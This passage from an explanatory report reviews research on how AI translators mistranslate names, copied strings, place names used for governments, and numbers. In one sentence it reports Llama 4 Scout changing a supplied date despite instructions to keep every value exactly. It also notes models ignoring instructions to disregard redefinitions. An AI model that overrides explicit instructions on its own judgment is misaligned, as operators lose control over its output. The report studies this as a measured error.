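Bae, Kil and colleagues (2026), in *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard*, studied an extreme version of this in the daily records of Korea's royal secretariat, which run from 1623 to 1910. In one passage, a minister's name begins with a character read "Sim" as a surname but "Chim" when it means "to sink". The software that supplied names to the translator gave "Chim-yeol", and the translator copied it. A scorer that used the same software would have marked the wrong name as correct.

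They then tested four models on 361 names that expert historians had marked. The lookup had supplied 244 of them and missed the other 117. With the lookup, each model got 55 to 170 more of the 244 names right, but three to eight fewer of the 117.

Bae and colleagues conclude that the measured gain depends on sharing a database, but this is a weaker objection to lookup than it sounds. The models never received the 117 names, so there was no reason to expect them to translate those names better. When the lookup did supply a name, it matched the human translation 97.8% of the time, so most of the gain was real. The bigger problem was that the lookup missed nearly a third of the names. These mostly belonged to obscure people, and only 4.3% of them were in the database at all.

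### Results from newer models

In April 2026, Zhou and colleagues published results for newer models on the same 49,606 questions. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, got 33.9% of the names right, and the open model Qwen3-235B got 31.1%. They also trained the much smaller Qwen3-14B to produce accepted names, which raised its accuracy from 23.7% to 31.9% on names not in its training data.

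These scores are lower than GPT-4o's 46.7%, but they don't show that name translation has got worse, because GPT-5-mini is a small model and the prompts and matching rules were different. Zhou and colleagues ignored capital letters and accents and took the accepted names from Wikidata's list of aliases. Similar differences may also explain part of the jump from GPT-4's 25.3% in 2024 to GPT-4o's 46.7% in 2025. The pattern across languages was similar, with GPT-5-mini best in Spanish (43%) and worst in Thai (16%).

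Sentence scores for stronger models don't measure how many names the models translate correctly. In *HardMTBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 97.5 out of 100 on xCOMET for one set of Chinese-to-English texts and 65.7 for a set that requires specialist knowledge.

### Why these rates do not apply to news

About 58% of the names in XC-Translate are titles of artworks, books, films, TV series and musical works, and 11% are names of people. Its 14 categories do not include companies, ministries, courts or political parties, which appear constantly in news. Most people in the news keep their names across languages that share an alphabet, but XC-Translate includes people like Mary of Burgundy, who becomes Maria di Borgogna in Italian. Qwen3-14B's score of only 22% on people is therefore weak evidence of how well it would translate a finance minister's name.

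Translators have to know some names in the news because a literal translation would be wrong. Poland's *Najwyższa Izba Kontroli*, for example, is the Supreme Audit Office in English, not the "Highest Chamber of Control". The number of errors such names add to a newspaper is proportional to how common they are. If, for illustration, one name in 50 were as difficult as those in XC-Translate, GPT-4o's 53% failure rate on them would add about one wrong name in every 94.

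News should be easier to translate than the test's 20-word questions, which give an AI translator little context, because an article often explains who someone is and mentions them several times. But every name in XC-Translate has a Wikidata entry, and a press officer whom a company hired last week probably does not, so looking up her name there would not help. XC-Translate also covers only translation from English, so it can't measure errors in foreign news that a reader sees in English.

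### Names in court judgments

Singh, Boyshana and colleagues (2026), in *Towards English–Mizo Legal Machine Translation*, counted name errors in running text. About 830,000 people speak Mizo, mainly in north-eastern India, where the high court's judgments are in English. The team trained a version of NLLB-200 on professionally translated judgments and tested it on 1,000 other sentences, most of them chosen for their legal terms, abbreviations or names.

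The human translator had copied 842 names unchanged into Mizo. The machine also copied 814 of them unchanged (96.7%), but corrupted 15 (1.8%) and dropped 13 (1.5%). Some of the corruptions were harmless, such as "Criminal Procedure Code, 1973" becoming "Code of Criminal Procedure, 1973", which is another correct way to cite the same law. But "District Councils" became "District Council", which could refer to a different body, and a reader of the Mizo version would have no reason to question it.

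If each name had the same independent chance of error, an article that mentions 12 names would have a 19% chance of containing at least one corrupted name, and a 33% chance of having at least one corrupted or missing. The figures for a newspaper could be higher or lower. The 842 include case numbers and dates as well as people and places, and they exclude every name that the human translator adapted, which are likely to be the hardest. Mizo also uses the Latin alphabet, so the translator could copy names letter by letter, which it could not do between English and Arabic. NLLB-200 is small by current standards, and there is little training data for Mizo.

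Abbreviations were about as reliable as names, with 203 of 208 copied exactly.

### Strings that only need copying

Some items, such as web addresses and bank account numbers, take no knowledge to translate because they should be identical in every language. In *Do Not Change Me*, Wisniewski, Pokrywka and Rostek (2025) tested how often AI translators leave such strings unchanged. They had a language model write sentences in English, German, Polish and Ukrainian, each containing a string from one of nine categories. They selected 1,000 sentences per category and language, or 36,000 in all, and eight systems translated each one into the other three languages. A translation passed only if its string matched the original character for character.

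| String | Google Translate | EuroLLM 9B | OPUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers | 98.4% | 98.4% | 68.1% |
| International bank account numbers | 95.5% | 98.6% | 40.5% |
| Web addresses | 88.5% | 95.2% | 38.1% |
| Email addresses | 85.7% | 92.1% | 30.3% |
| Codes that mix letters and digits | 87.4% | 87.8% | 71.7% |
| Average of all nine categories | 93.3% | 95.9% | 45.7% |

EuroLLM, an open language model trained partly on translations, had the highest average of the eight systems. OPUS, a collection of small translators that each handle one direction, had the lowest. Emojis greatly lowered the averages of the weaker systems. Five of the eight copied fewer than 6% of the emojis, which Wisniewski and colleagues attribute to how those models split text into tokens.

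International bank account numbers contain check digits, so banking software will reject most altered ones. Phone numbers don't, so a wrong digit could connect a reader to a stranger. The systems tested are from 2025 or earlier and the sentences are artificial, so the exact rates may not hold for a current system translating real articles.

Results also depended on the source language. Google Translate copied 97.6% of strings correctly when it translated from English, but only 91.9% on average in the other nine directions. From Polish into English, it copied 91.7% correctly.

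## Why does a translator put in the wrong name?

AI translators copy names fairly reliably when both languages use the same alphabet. Most wrong names appear when the software has to spell a name in another script or choose between several possible translations. It then relies on what it learned in training, which may include little or nothing about a rare name.

### Rare names in pieces

An AI translator has a fixed set of tokens. A famous name may have its own token, but the software splits a rare name into fragments. Some fragments also occur in ordinary words, and the software may translate them as if they were those words. In an example from *Can Your Context-Aware MT System Pass the DiP Benchmark Tests?* (2020), a farmer from the German village of Füchtorf became "the Feeding-Community farmer" in translation, and his products were then described as "made in Feed orf".

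Smaller errors are harder to notice. In the Mizo court judgments, Singh and colleagues found rare names changed by a letter, as when "Practices" became "Practises". A one-letter change to a surname like Keller can produce another real surname.

Sant, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MultimodalHugs*, tried to avoid the fragments by adapting a neural translator to read each Hebrew word as a small picture, which cut the number of tokens by 45%. In a small check, one native Hebrew speaker judged the English better than the original system's in 46% of cases and worse in 24%. The picture version was especially good with names, while the original was better at copying words exactly.

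Fragments aren't the whole explanation. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether two names, such as a pen name and a birth name, belonged to the same person. They used 601 pairs with established spellings in both Latin letters and Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. When the questions were in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, accepted 35.1% of the matching pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5% in Devanagari. It split the Devanagari names into about three times as many pieces.

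The team then converted the Devanagari names to Latin letters automatically, which cut the average name from 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4. Accuracy did not reliably recover, but it did when they used the Latin spelling that people actually use, which the automatic conversion had produced for fewer than 5% of names. So whether that exact spelling appeared in the model's training data seems to matter more than how many tokens the name is split into.

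The model could also distinguish matching from non-matching pairs better than its answers suggested. It output "no" for nearly every pair, but adding a fixed amount to its score for "yes" raised its average accuracy on the two kinds of pairs from 53% to 88%.

### Spellings that lose information

Arabic, Persian and Hebrew normally leave out short vowels. The same four Arabic letters can stand for Mohammed, Muhammad or Mohamed, and the Arabic text doesn't show which spelling is on the man's passport. Persian is a convenient test because Iranians write it in an Arabic-based script and Tajiks write it in Cyrillic, which includes the vowels. In *ParsTranslit*, Merchant and Tang (2025) trained a model to convert between the two. It scored 92.3 out of 100 for matching character sequences from Cyrillic to the Arabic-based script, and 87.9 in the other direction, where it had to restore the vowels.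 The Arabic-based script also has no capital letters, so the software has to work out which words are names before it can capitalise them.

Converting in the other direction can lose information too. Merchant and Tang explain that the Arabic-based script has several letters that now sound alike in Persian, and the Cyrillic spelling merges them, so words that look different in Iran can look identical in Tajikistan. Thai also has several letters for some sounds, so a translator can't work out the Thai spelling of a name from its sound alone.

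The Chinese surname 謝 is usually spelled Xie in mainland China, Hsieh in Taiwan and Tse in Hong Kong, so a translator has to know where the person comes from. Chinese newspapers also write English names by sound, so 布朗 can be Brown or Browne.

In *Cultivar*, Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) measured how much such differences matter. They took 200 sentences with at least two names each from FLORES, a widely used translation test, and replaced the names and other local details with those of another country. GPT-5.5 drafted the changes, and people who had lived in each country corrected them. This produced 27 versions in 21 languages or dialects, which 32 open models translated into English.

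A Chinese speaker then counted the errors that ten of the models made in Chinese sentences about China, Britain and the United States. Mistakes in pinyin, the standard Latin spelling of Mandarin, made up 54 of the 277 errors in the sentences about China and none in the other two sets. Chinese sentences about Singapore had the largest fall of all 27 versions, scoring 4.3 points below the original sentences on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words match a human translation. One likely reason is that many Singaporeans spell their names according to southern Chinese languages, so 陈 is often Tan instead of Chen.

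Latin spelling also loses information about how a name sounds. In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers to check the human translations in the FLORES+ test. The Japanese version spelled Aldwych, an area of London, as "arudowikku", although the name ends in a "ch" sound.

### Names made of ordinary words

Some names look like ordinary phrases. *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about a film's score on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. The name should be spelled by sound in Korean, but a word-for-word translation refers to spoiled fruit.

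The software has no general rule for when to translate the words in a name. *ParaNames 1.0* (Sälevä and Lignos, 2024) points out that Finnish translates the "North" in North Carolina but leaves New York unchanged. Human translators struggle with this as well. Taguchi and colleagues found that the translator into South Azerbaijani had translated the name of the racing car Black Beauty using the local words for "black" and "beautiful", while the reviewer wanted the English name spelled by sound.

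Lee and colleagues had bilingual annotators check 13 models' English-to-Korean translations of questions from XC-Translate, the test of difficult names. The annotators found a wrong name in 266 of the 650 outputs (41%), and literal and sound-based translations were among the main faults. That rate probably overstates how often models get names wrong when they actually translate. The annotators also marked 308 outputs as inappropriate responses, for instance because the model had answered the question instead of translating it. Only 459 outputs had any error, so at least 115 of those with a wrong name were also inappropriate responses.

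### Two people or places with one name

In an English article, "Georgia" could mean the country, which is *Georgien* in German, or the American state, which is *Georgia*. Either name gives a fluent German sentence. The headline "Georgia to recount votes" could refer to either place, so the translator needs the rest of the article to choose the right name.

Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When Names Cross Scripts*, tested how much context helps AI systems compare people from the Mongol empire and its neighbours. Five of their pairs were different people with identical names, such as two women called Oghul Qaimish. Given only the names, five AI systems got none of the 25 answers right. Given descriptions from historical sources as well, they got 24 right and declined to answer once. Five pairs is a very small sample, and the systems were comparing people rather than translating. Names also misled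 one small model, Qwen3-8B. It correctly distinguished the people in ten pairs using descriptions alone, but wrongly judged each pair to be the same person when it also saw the names.

Newspaper shorthand adds to the ambiguity. In Japanese headlines 米 means the United States, but the character also means "rice" and appears in surnames. *Think Before You Link* (2026) describes a model that had to match names in text to database entries. It treated 米 as a surname and searched for that instead of the United States. It made the same mistake with 英, the shorthand for the United Kingdom.

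### Sentences translated in isolation

A Taiwanese article might introduce the former president Ma Ying-jeou by his full name and later call him only 馬, which is also the word for "horse". Software that translates one sentence at a time no longer has the full name when it reaches the short one, so it may translate the surname as "horse". Even if it recognises a surname, it may spell it differently from one paragraph to the next, so that one person looks like two to an English reader.

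*DelTA* (2024) measured how often a language model translated a proper name the same way as at its first appearance in a document. The model was more consistent when it translated more sentences at once, but it also left out more sentences. The DelTA system therefore translates sentence by sentence and keeps a list of the names it has already translated. According to the survey *Beyond the Sentence* (2025), the system looks up each name in this list and reuses the earlier translation.

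Consistency is not accuracy, however. If the first translation names the wrong person, the list repeats the mistake throughout the article.

### Translation by way of English

Much of the text available for training pairs another language with English, so some software translates Chinese into Japanese, for example, by first translating it into English. Every loss described above can then happen twice, and the second step has no access to the original.

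Taguchi and colleagues give an example from a text originally written in English. The FLORES+ sentence mentions two Taiwanese politicians only as "Hsieh" and "Ma". A Japanese newspaper would normally write their names in Chinese characters, which the English doesn't give. The human translator recognised the two men and wrote their full names, 謝長廷 and 馬英九. The reviewer marked the added given names as errors and replaced both names with Japanese phonetic spellings. Software without the translator's background knowledge could have relied only on the sound of the names, and many Chinese surnames sound like "Ma" or "Hsieh" to a Japanese reader.

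A similar loss occurred in reverse in the British sentences of the Chinese test by Chen and colleagues, because the models had to recover English names from Chinese characters. The ten models made 171 name errors in these sentences and 131 in the American ones, whose names had also gone through Chinese. Neither study compared direct translation with translation through English, so they don't show how many name errors the extra step adds.

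### Names replaced from memory

A large language model needs its background knowledge to translate names, since it can't work out the Italian title *Il Giovane Holden* from the words "The Catcher in the Rye". But the same knowledge could override the source text. A model might replace an unknown official with a famous one who has a similar name. A model trained on data from after January 2025 might also translate "former president Donald Trump" in a 2023 article as "President Trump".

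No published test appears to have measured how often this happens in translated news. Researchers could easily test it by replacing the names of well-known officials in real articles with invented ones and counting how often the translation restored the originals. Existing experiments each test part of the question.

Chen and colleagues came close because they had swapped the names in sentences that many models had probably seen in training. They counted how often words from the old English version reappeared in the new translations. The average was 0.89%. SmolLM could barely translate yet scored 0.85%, which suggests that most of these words appeared by coincidence. But the new names were all plausible, so the models had no obvious falsehood to correct.

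Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, did use falsehoods. They collected facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, then made altered versions by swapping in other names, places or dates, and fictional versions with invented ones. Nine open models had to write the facts out as sentences in four languages. A stronger model, Kimi K3, rated how faithful each sentence was to the facts supplied, on a scale from 1 to 5:

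| Models | True facts | Invented names and details | Altered facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |

The differences are tiny and may partly come from the rater, since another model used as judge found an effect three to four times as large. Names show the same pattern. Large models added or substituted a wrong name in 0.6% of outputs when they had classified the facts as true and in 0.7% when they had classified them as altered. For small models, the rates were 2.1% and 4.7%.

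Models did sometimes correct the supplied data. When it dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year, despite instructions to keep every value exactly. That battle is famous, but most of the other facts were obscure, and even the best model could tell true, altered and invented ones apart only 54% of the time. A model can't restore a fact it never learned, so the small average effect may understate the risk for the names of presidents and prime ministers.

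In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) tested Chinese-to-English translation with common nouns instead of names. They put ordinary words into sentences where the words made no sense, such as one asking whether programmers were ripe. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, gave the usual translation of the word 85.6% of the time in sensible sentences and 71.0% in the odd ones, and the rate fell for every model. This suggests that an improbable source sentence can lead a model to produce a more likely meaning, which matters because news often reports unlikely events.

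Other evidence is more indirect. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) found that models often fell back on stored knowledge when a puzzle asked them to assume something different, but it tested reasoning, not translation. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) used a language model to translate deliberately false statements, with the instruction "DO NOT correct it to match real-world facts." The researchers evidently saw a risk that the model would correct them, but the instruction doesn't show how often it would have done so otherwise.

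Taken together, these experiments suggest that capable models seldom replace names wholesale. How often they update a politician's office remains unknown.

### Which names fail most

Systems get obscure names wrong more often than famous ones. *Think Before You Link* reports an error rate of 31.1% for rare people, places and things and 8.4% for the rest, though it tested matching names to a database, not translation. Lee and colleagues sorted the names in their Korean test by Wikipedia page views and found that popularity affected the translation of the name but hardly affected the score for the whole sentence. The variation they report for names is 0.00224 on a scale from 0 to 1. If that is a statistical variance, as seems likely, the typical spread was about five percentage points.

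Script adds to the problem. Gopal and colleagues repeated their test in Malayalam, a southern Indian language with its own script. Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 5.3% of the matching pairs, about half its rate for the same people in Devanagari. The share of name errors also depends on the language pair. In the WMT data that Kim and colleagues analysed, it was far higher from Hebrew into English than from English into Spanish.

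Models do best with American subjects, even in other languages. In the test by Chen and colleagues, Chinese text about the United States scored 0.9 BLEU points higher than the original sentences, while Chinese text about China scored 1.5 points lower. Readers who depend on translated Chinese news therefore face more errors in reports about China than in reports about the United States.

There is less evidence on which types of name AI translators get wrong. Across the 13 models in the Korean test, accuracy was highest for names of plants and natural places, but that is weak evidence about how well they translate the names of ministries and companies in the news.

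### What larger models have and haven't fixed

Chen and colleagues' hand count included six versions of the Qwen3.5 model family. The table adds up the errors in Chinese sentences about all three countries and counts pinyin mistakes as name errors.

| Size (billions of parameters) | Errors in names | Other errors | Names as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102 | 62 | 62% |
| 4 | 59 | 26 | 69% |
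| 9 | 36 | 18 | 67% |
| 27 | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| 35 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| 122 | 18 | 9 | 67% |

Name errors fell by more than 80%, as did all other errors, so names still made up about two-thirds of the total. Most of the improvement came before models reached 27 billion parameters. Names' share is high because every sentence contained at least two names. A single person counted the errors. All 32 models were open and fit on two graphics processors, so the best commercial models probably make fewer errors.

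Longer context has helped most with inconsistent names and with people or places that share a name, because the missing information is usually elsewhere in the article. It helps much less with lost vowels or Chinese surnames, unless the article includes the Latin spelling.

The gap between scripts has been harder to close. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, accepted matching pairs 25.8 points less often in Devanagari than in Latin letters, about the same gap as the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Sarvam-M, a model of the same size adapted to Indian languages, had a gap of 6.9 points, but it also wrongly accepted about a third of the pairs that were different people. Training on the language may therefore help more than size. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) tested models on matching records of people and companies in a sanctions database. Language models were about 2 points ahead of a rule-based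 system in 2023 and more than 7 points ahead by late 2025, but their remaining errors were concentrated in names spelled differently in Latin, Cyrillic and Arabic letters and in small data-entry mistakes.

Larger models are also better at using a supplied translation. When Wu and colleagues gave familiar Chinese words new meanings in the prompt, the larger model in each of four families adopted the new meaning more often than the smaller one. A large model should therefore follow a newsroom's list of approved names more reliably, including any wrong entries. Seven of the nine models mostly used the new meanings even when told to ignore them.

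## What goes wrong when a place name stands for a government?

An AI translator can spell a place name correctly and still mislead the reader, because the name may be a metonym, a word that stands for something associated with it. In a political story, "Beijing" usually means the Chinese government, "Downing Street" the British prime minister's office, and "Brussels" the European Union's institutions. "Kasumigaseki", a district of Tokyo, means the civil servants who work in the ministries there.

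Place names that stand for governments are common in foreign news. Brdar (2015), in *Metonymic chains and synonymy*, counted the names of capitals used this way in the international news of eight daily papers, on seven days between 2001 and 2007. The English papers had 2.82 per 1,000 words, the German ones 2.65, the Croatian 1.85 and the Hungarian 1.77. At the English rate, a 600-word article contains one or two. House style also matters, since one of the two Croatian papers supplied 59 of the 71 Croatian examples.

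### What a place name can stand for

A place name can also stand for things other than a government. *SemEval-2007 Task 08* (Markert and Nissim, 2007) sorted the uses of country names for an early contest in recognising metonymy, and *Referential Metonymy across Languages* (Brdar-Szabó and Brdar, 2003) collected uses of city names from newspapers.

| The name stands for | Example | Collected by |
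|---|---|---|
| A government | "America did once try to ban alcohol" | Markert and Nissim |
| A sports team | "England lost in the semi-final" | Markert and Nissim |
| A war | "Vietnam" in a list of things that haunted Bill Clinton's campaign | Markert and Nissim |
| A stock exchange | "Kuala Lumpur rose by 6.1%" | Brdar-Szabó and Brdar |
| A court | "The Hague", for the tribunal there | Brdar-Szabó and Brdar |

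The names of buildings and districts work the same way, as when "the Pentagon" means the American military leadership or "Silicon Valley" means technology companies. These meanings can change. After South Korea's president moved his office to the Yongsan district of Seoul in 2022, Korean newspapers began to use "Yongsan" for the presidential office. A model with older training data might treat it only as the name of a district.

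### Four ways to translate the name

A translator can keep the place name, replace it with the right or wrong government body, or treat it as the literal place. For example, the invented Japanese sentence 霞が関は国家公務員の削減案に反発している literally means "Kasumigaseki is pushing back against a plan to cut national civil service jobs." In this scenario, the cabinet wrote the plan and the ministries dislike it.

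| What the translator does | Constructed translation | What an English reader would think |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the name | **Kasumigaseki** is pushing back against a plan to cut civil service jobs. | Depends on whether the reader knows the usage |
| Expands it to the right body | **Japan's ministries** are pushing back against a plan to cut civil service jobs. | The ministries oppose the plan, which is correct |
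| Expands it to the wrong body | **Japan's cabinet** is pushing back against a plan to cut civil service jobs. | The cabinet opposes the plan, when in fact it wrote it |
| Reads it as the literal place | **Residents of Kasumigaseki** are pushing back against a plan to cut civil service jobs. | There is a neighbourhood protest |

The cabinet and residents versions are silent errors, because both are fluent and either could be true.

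### When keeping the name misleads

Keeping the name is the most cautious choice, since it adds nothing to the source. It works for "Washington" or "Beijing" in most languages, but a reader who has never heard of Kasumigaseki might take it for a company or a politician.

A familiar name can be worse, because the reader may be sure of the wrong meaning. In another constructed example, the Dutch headline "Den Haag wil strengere regels voor wapenexport" literally translates as "The Hague wants stricter rules on arms exports". Dutch readers know that "The Hague" here means their government, which sits in that city although Amsterdam is the capital. Many English readers associate the city with international courts and could conclude that judges want the rules. Every word of the translation is correct, so an annotator might mark no error.

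Articles also switch between names for the same government. Brdar quotes an *Irish Times* report in which Croatia and Serbia ban each other's vehicles and "Zagreb" then blames a computer problem for stopping Serbs at the border. A reader who doesn't know that Zagreb is Croatia's capital can't tell which side is making the excuse.

Grammar can cause a similar confusion. In Croatian, "Washington" is masculine, but the word for "government" is feminine. Brdar-Szabó and Brdar show that if the next sentence begins with a pronoun of either gender, Croatian readers tend to think it refers to someone new. The natural choice is to leave the pronoun out. A translator that keeps the "it" from an English article could therefore seem to introduce another party.

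### When the translator has to expand

Some metonyms become unacceptable when translated literally. Kamei and Wakao (1992), in *Metonymy*, asked native speakers of English, Chinese and Japanese to judge 25 sentences, which were translated directly for the Chinese and Japanese speakers. "He read Mao" was acceptable in English and Japanese but not in Chinese. "The sign said fishing was prohibited here" was acceptable in English and Chinese but not in Japanese.

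Kamei and Wakao drew a rule from this. Software should try to work out what every metonym means, then keep the original wording if the target language allows it and spell out the meaning if it doesn't. The rule covers whether the wording sounds natural but not whether readers know what a name stands for. They thought it was unrealistic to expect software to judge that at the time. "The Hague" would stay as it is under their rule.

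Onyshkevych (1998) notes in *Nominal Metonymy Processing* that the Japanese translation of "The newspaper fired the editor in chief" needs *shinbunsha* (newspaper company), because *shinbun* alone would make the sentence hard to understand.

Expanding a place name is risky because the source often doesn't say which body acted. Brdar cites a Chinese sentence in which 北京 ("Beijing") approves a mainland headquarters for the Tzu Chi Foundation, a Buddhist charity from Taiwan. "The Chinese government" is a safe expansion. Naming a ministry would be a guess, and a wrong guess would credit the decision to officials who had no part in it. A general description is usually safer unless the article names the body elsewhere.

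### Sentences that invite a literal reading

Hungarian and Croatian journalists often name the capital as a location instead of making it the subject of the sentence. Brdar-Szabó and Brdar give the Hungarian example "Moszkvában most úgy látják", literally "in Moscow they now see it this way", which they translate as "Moscow now thinks". An AI translator could easily write "People in Moscow now think", which would present a government's position as public opinion.

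In Croatian newspapers, researchers found roughly one such phrase for every four ordinary uses of a capital's name to mean a government. They found similar examples in Russian and Spanish. The construction is rare in English, so software trained mostly on English may have seen few good translations of it.

### How well software recognises metonymy

Research has concentrated on the easier problem of deciding whether a name is literal or metonymic. The 2007 contest used country names in passages from a large collection of British texts. Of the 908 test examples, 721 were literal, so a program that always answered "literal" would be right 79.4% of the time. The best of the five systems reached 85.2%, and two scored below 79.4%.

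In *Vancouver Welcomes You! Minimalist Location Metonymy Resolution* (2017), Gritta, Pilehvar and colleagues built a more balanced test, ReLocaR, from Wikipedia sentences that mention a country or a capital city. They estimated that about 20% of place names in ordinary text are metonyms, but they discarded literal examples until the two kinds were equally common. Their best system got 84.8% right, which is a much better result than the similar figure from 2007 because always answering "literal" would have scored only about 49%.

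The two datasets classify governments differently. Markert and Nissim treat "Britain's current account deficit" as literal because Britain is a political entity, while Gritta and colleagues count political entities as metonyms. Systems trained on one dataset and tested on the other got only 62% to 69% right, which Gritta and colleagues attribute to the difference in definitions.

In some sentences, a place name can mean either the place or its government. *Target Word Masking for Location Metonymy Resolution* (2020) examined 150 errors by a later system, including one in a sentence about "aid from Malaysia to Kosovo", where "Malaysia" fits both readings. A translator can keep "Malaysia" there, so some recognition errors would do no harm in translation.

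Newer work tests large language models. *ConMeC* (2025) covers common nouns, and one of its sentences describes the town of Sitka as a "Yiddish-speaking metropolis". Here "metropolis" refers to the people who live there, but a model interpreted it as only the city. For *MetFuse* (2026), Ghosh and Jiang had a small language model rewrite 1,000 Wikipedia sentences by replacing people with places or institutions, so that "The researchers formed a rational statement" became "The laboratory formed a rational statement", and people checked the results. Four other models then judged whether the noun was a metonym, once with an ordinary verb and once with a metaphorical verb such as "sculpted".

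| Model | Metonyms recognised, ordinary verb | Metonyms recognised, metaphorical verb |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 92.5% | 96.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.8% | 97.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 95.4% | 97.0% |

A violent or colourful verb makes it clearer that the subject must be people, so "Downing Street slams the report" should be slightly easier to translate correctly than "Downing Street is cautious about the report". The strongest current models probably do better than all four.

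But the test is easier than news in one important way, because the noun itself was a strong clue. The literal sentences used nouns such as "researchers", and the metonymic ones used nouns such as "laboratory". The models never had to tell whether "Beijing" meant the city or the government.

In an accidental example from the same dataset, "The police exposed the crime ring in 1956" became "NYPD exposed the crime ring in 1956", although the original sentence doesn't say which police force it was. The human checkers accepted the change.

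### Recognising a metonym is not translating it

A model can recognize that "Kasumigaseki" doesn't mean a place in a given sentence and still choose the wrong body. Onyshkevych's system, which searched a network of about 7,000 linked concepts, shows how. In "The White House said it does not know", "said" needs a human subject and the White House is a building, so the software looked for a path from the building to a human and found the president, who lives there. It found the right path for 47 of 50 metonyms from two American newspapers. But if a press secretary had made the statement, "the president said" would be a false attribution.

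Work on Asian languages has also not covered translation. *Metonymy Interpretation Using X NO Y Examples* (2000) tested a program that interpreted Japanese metonyms using newspaper text. The program got 23 of 41 textbook sentences right, and six of the others had an acceptable literal reading. A broader survey, *Computational Approaches to the Detection of Lesser-Known Rhetorical Figures* (Kühn, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2024), left out the interpretation of figures of speech because there was so little research on it.

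It is not known how often AI translators make metonymy errors. There seems to be no published count of these errors in translation in English or Chinese research, though one may exist in Japanese or Korean. The closest work to a count is the NAIMES project, which runs from 2025 to 2027 and tests how ChatGPT translates institutional names from English, German and Czech into Spanish. Its list of known difficulties includes phrases such as "Brussels warns", but it has not yet posted results.

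### A test that would measure the rate

Researchers have built tests for similar problems. *MMTE* (2024) had people evaluate translations of metaphors from English into Chinese and Italian. *From Words to Worlds* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to find Chinese sentences that might contain idioms or other cultural expressions. Annotators then marked the exact words in both the Chinese and a human English translation, and reduced about 12,000 candidates to 7,959. None of the five categories is metonymy, but the same method would work for it.

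For each of several languages, the test could take 500 random sentences from published news in which a place name stands for an institution. Each sentence should come with the rest of its article, as it would in a newsroom. The test also needs sentences that use the same names literally, such as one about a burst pipe in Kasumigaseki, to catch software that replaces every such name with an institution. Disputed names, such as the Senkaku Islands, which China calls the Diaoyu Islands, belong in a different test because they refer to the place itself.

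Two editors who follow politics in the source country would read each article and list the bodies that the name could mean. For the constructed Japanese sentence, they might accept "Japan's ministries", "Japan's civil service" and "Kasumigaseki, the centre of Japan's bureaucracy" as translations. They would put "Kasumigaseki" alone in a separate list of kept names. M-ETA would not work here if its list contained only official names, because it would count "Kasumigaseki" as correct and "Japan's ministries" as wrong.

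**Scoring rule.** Two annotators would sort every translation into the four outcomes, with a fifth for names that the translator dropped, and a third annotator would settle disagreements. People have to do this because automatic scores are a poor guide. When Han and colleagues compared COMET with human judgements of whether the marked expression was right, the correlation was only 0.445, where 1 is perfect agreement. For each kept name, readers without the source would then choose from a list of bodies who had acted. The share of cases in which a reader gets the wrong idea is

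$$R = \frac{W + L + mK}{N}$$

where *W* is the number of wrong expansions, *L* the number of literal readings, *K* the number of kept names, *m* the share of readers who misidentify a kept name, and *N* the number of sentences. The formula assumes that wrong expansions and literal readings mislead everyone. Dropped names would get their own count, as omissions.

Suppose a system keeps the place name in 400 of 500 sentences, replaces it with the correct government in 60 and the wrong one in 25, and treats it as a literal place in 15. The last two groups are outright errors, which makes the error rate 8%, with a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. If a quarter of readers misidentify the kept names, *R*, which also counts those misreadings, rises to 28%. Researchers should publish both figures, because editors can reduce the second by adding a short explanation after an unfamiliar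 name, without changing the AI translator.

At Brdar's rate for English newspapers, an 8% error rate would mean about one wrong body or literal reading in every seven 600-word articles.

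## Which facts besides names get changed?

A translated article can name every person and institution correctly and still misreport what they did. *From Outliers to Errors* (Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso, 2026) counted several kinds of factual error. Four leading language models translated 1,700 passages of Pali, the language of early Buddhist scripture, into English. A panel of three other models judged the 1,203 translations that differed most from published human versions and graded 169 of them as major errors. Grok 4.3 made 116 of these, so the table shows it separately from GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

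| Major error | Grok 4.3 (1,700 translations) | Other three models (5,100 translations) |
|---|---|---|
| Text left out | 48 | 4 |
| Wrong person acting or acted on | 10 | 12 |
| Content added | 13 | 7 |
| Negation lost or changed | 13 | 5 |
| Religious term mistranslated | 19 | 16 |

Lists and numbers accounted for only five major errors across all four models, but the passages were scripture, which doesn't contain news figures such as budgets and exchange rates. The counts are probably too low, because the panel did not see the other 5,597 translations. When one of the researchers checked 200 of those, three had major errors. The passages were also short, in an ancient language and presented without context, so the error rates don't apply to news.

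### Numbers, dates and units

Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand (万) and a hundred million (亿), so a translator into English has to convert them. In *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on numbers from real business texts. The models got about 99% of decimals right. They did worst on large units, averaging 82% right into Chinese and 78% into English. BLOOMZ-7B pulled the English average down by getting only 11% right, while the median model got 87%.

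One test sentence describes a company with revenue of more than $100 billion, a net profit of $50 million and assets of $350 billion. The smallest Llama 3.1 model changed the revenue to $10 billion, and the largest changed the assets to $3.5 trillion. Google Translate got every figure right but dropped the words "net profit", so in its version revenue "exceeded $100 billion, reaching $50 million".

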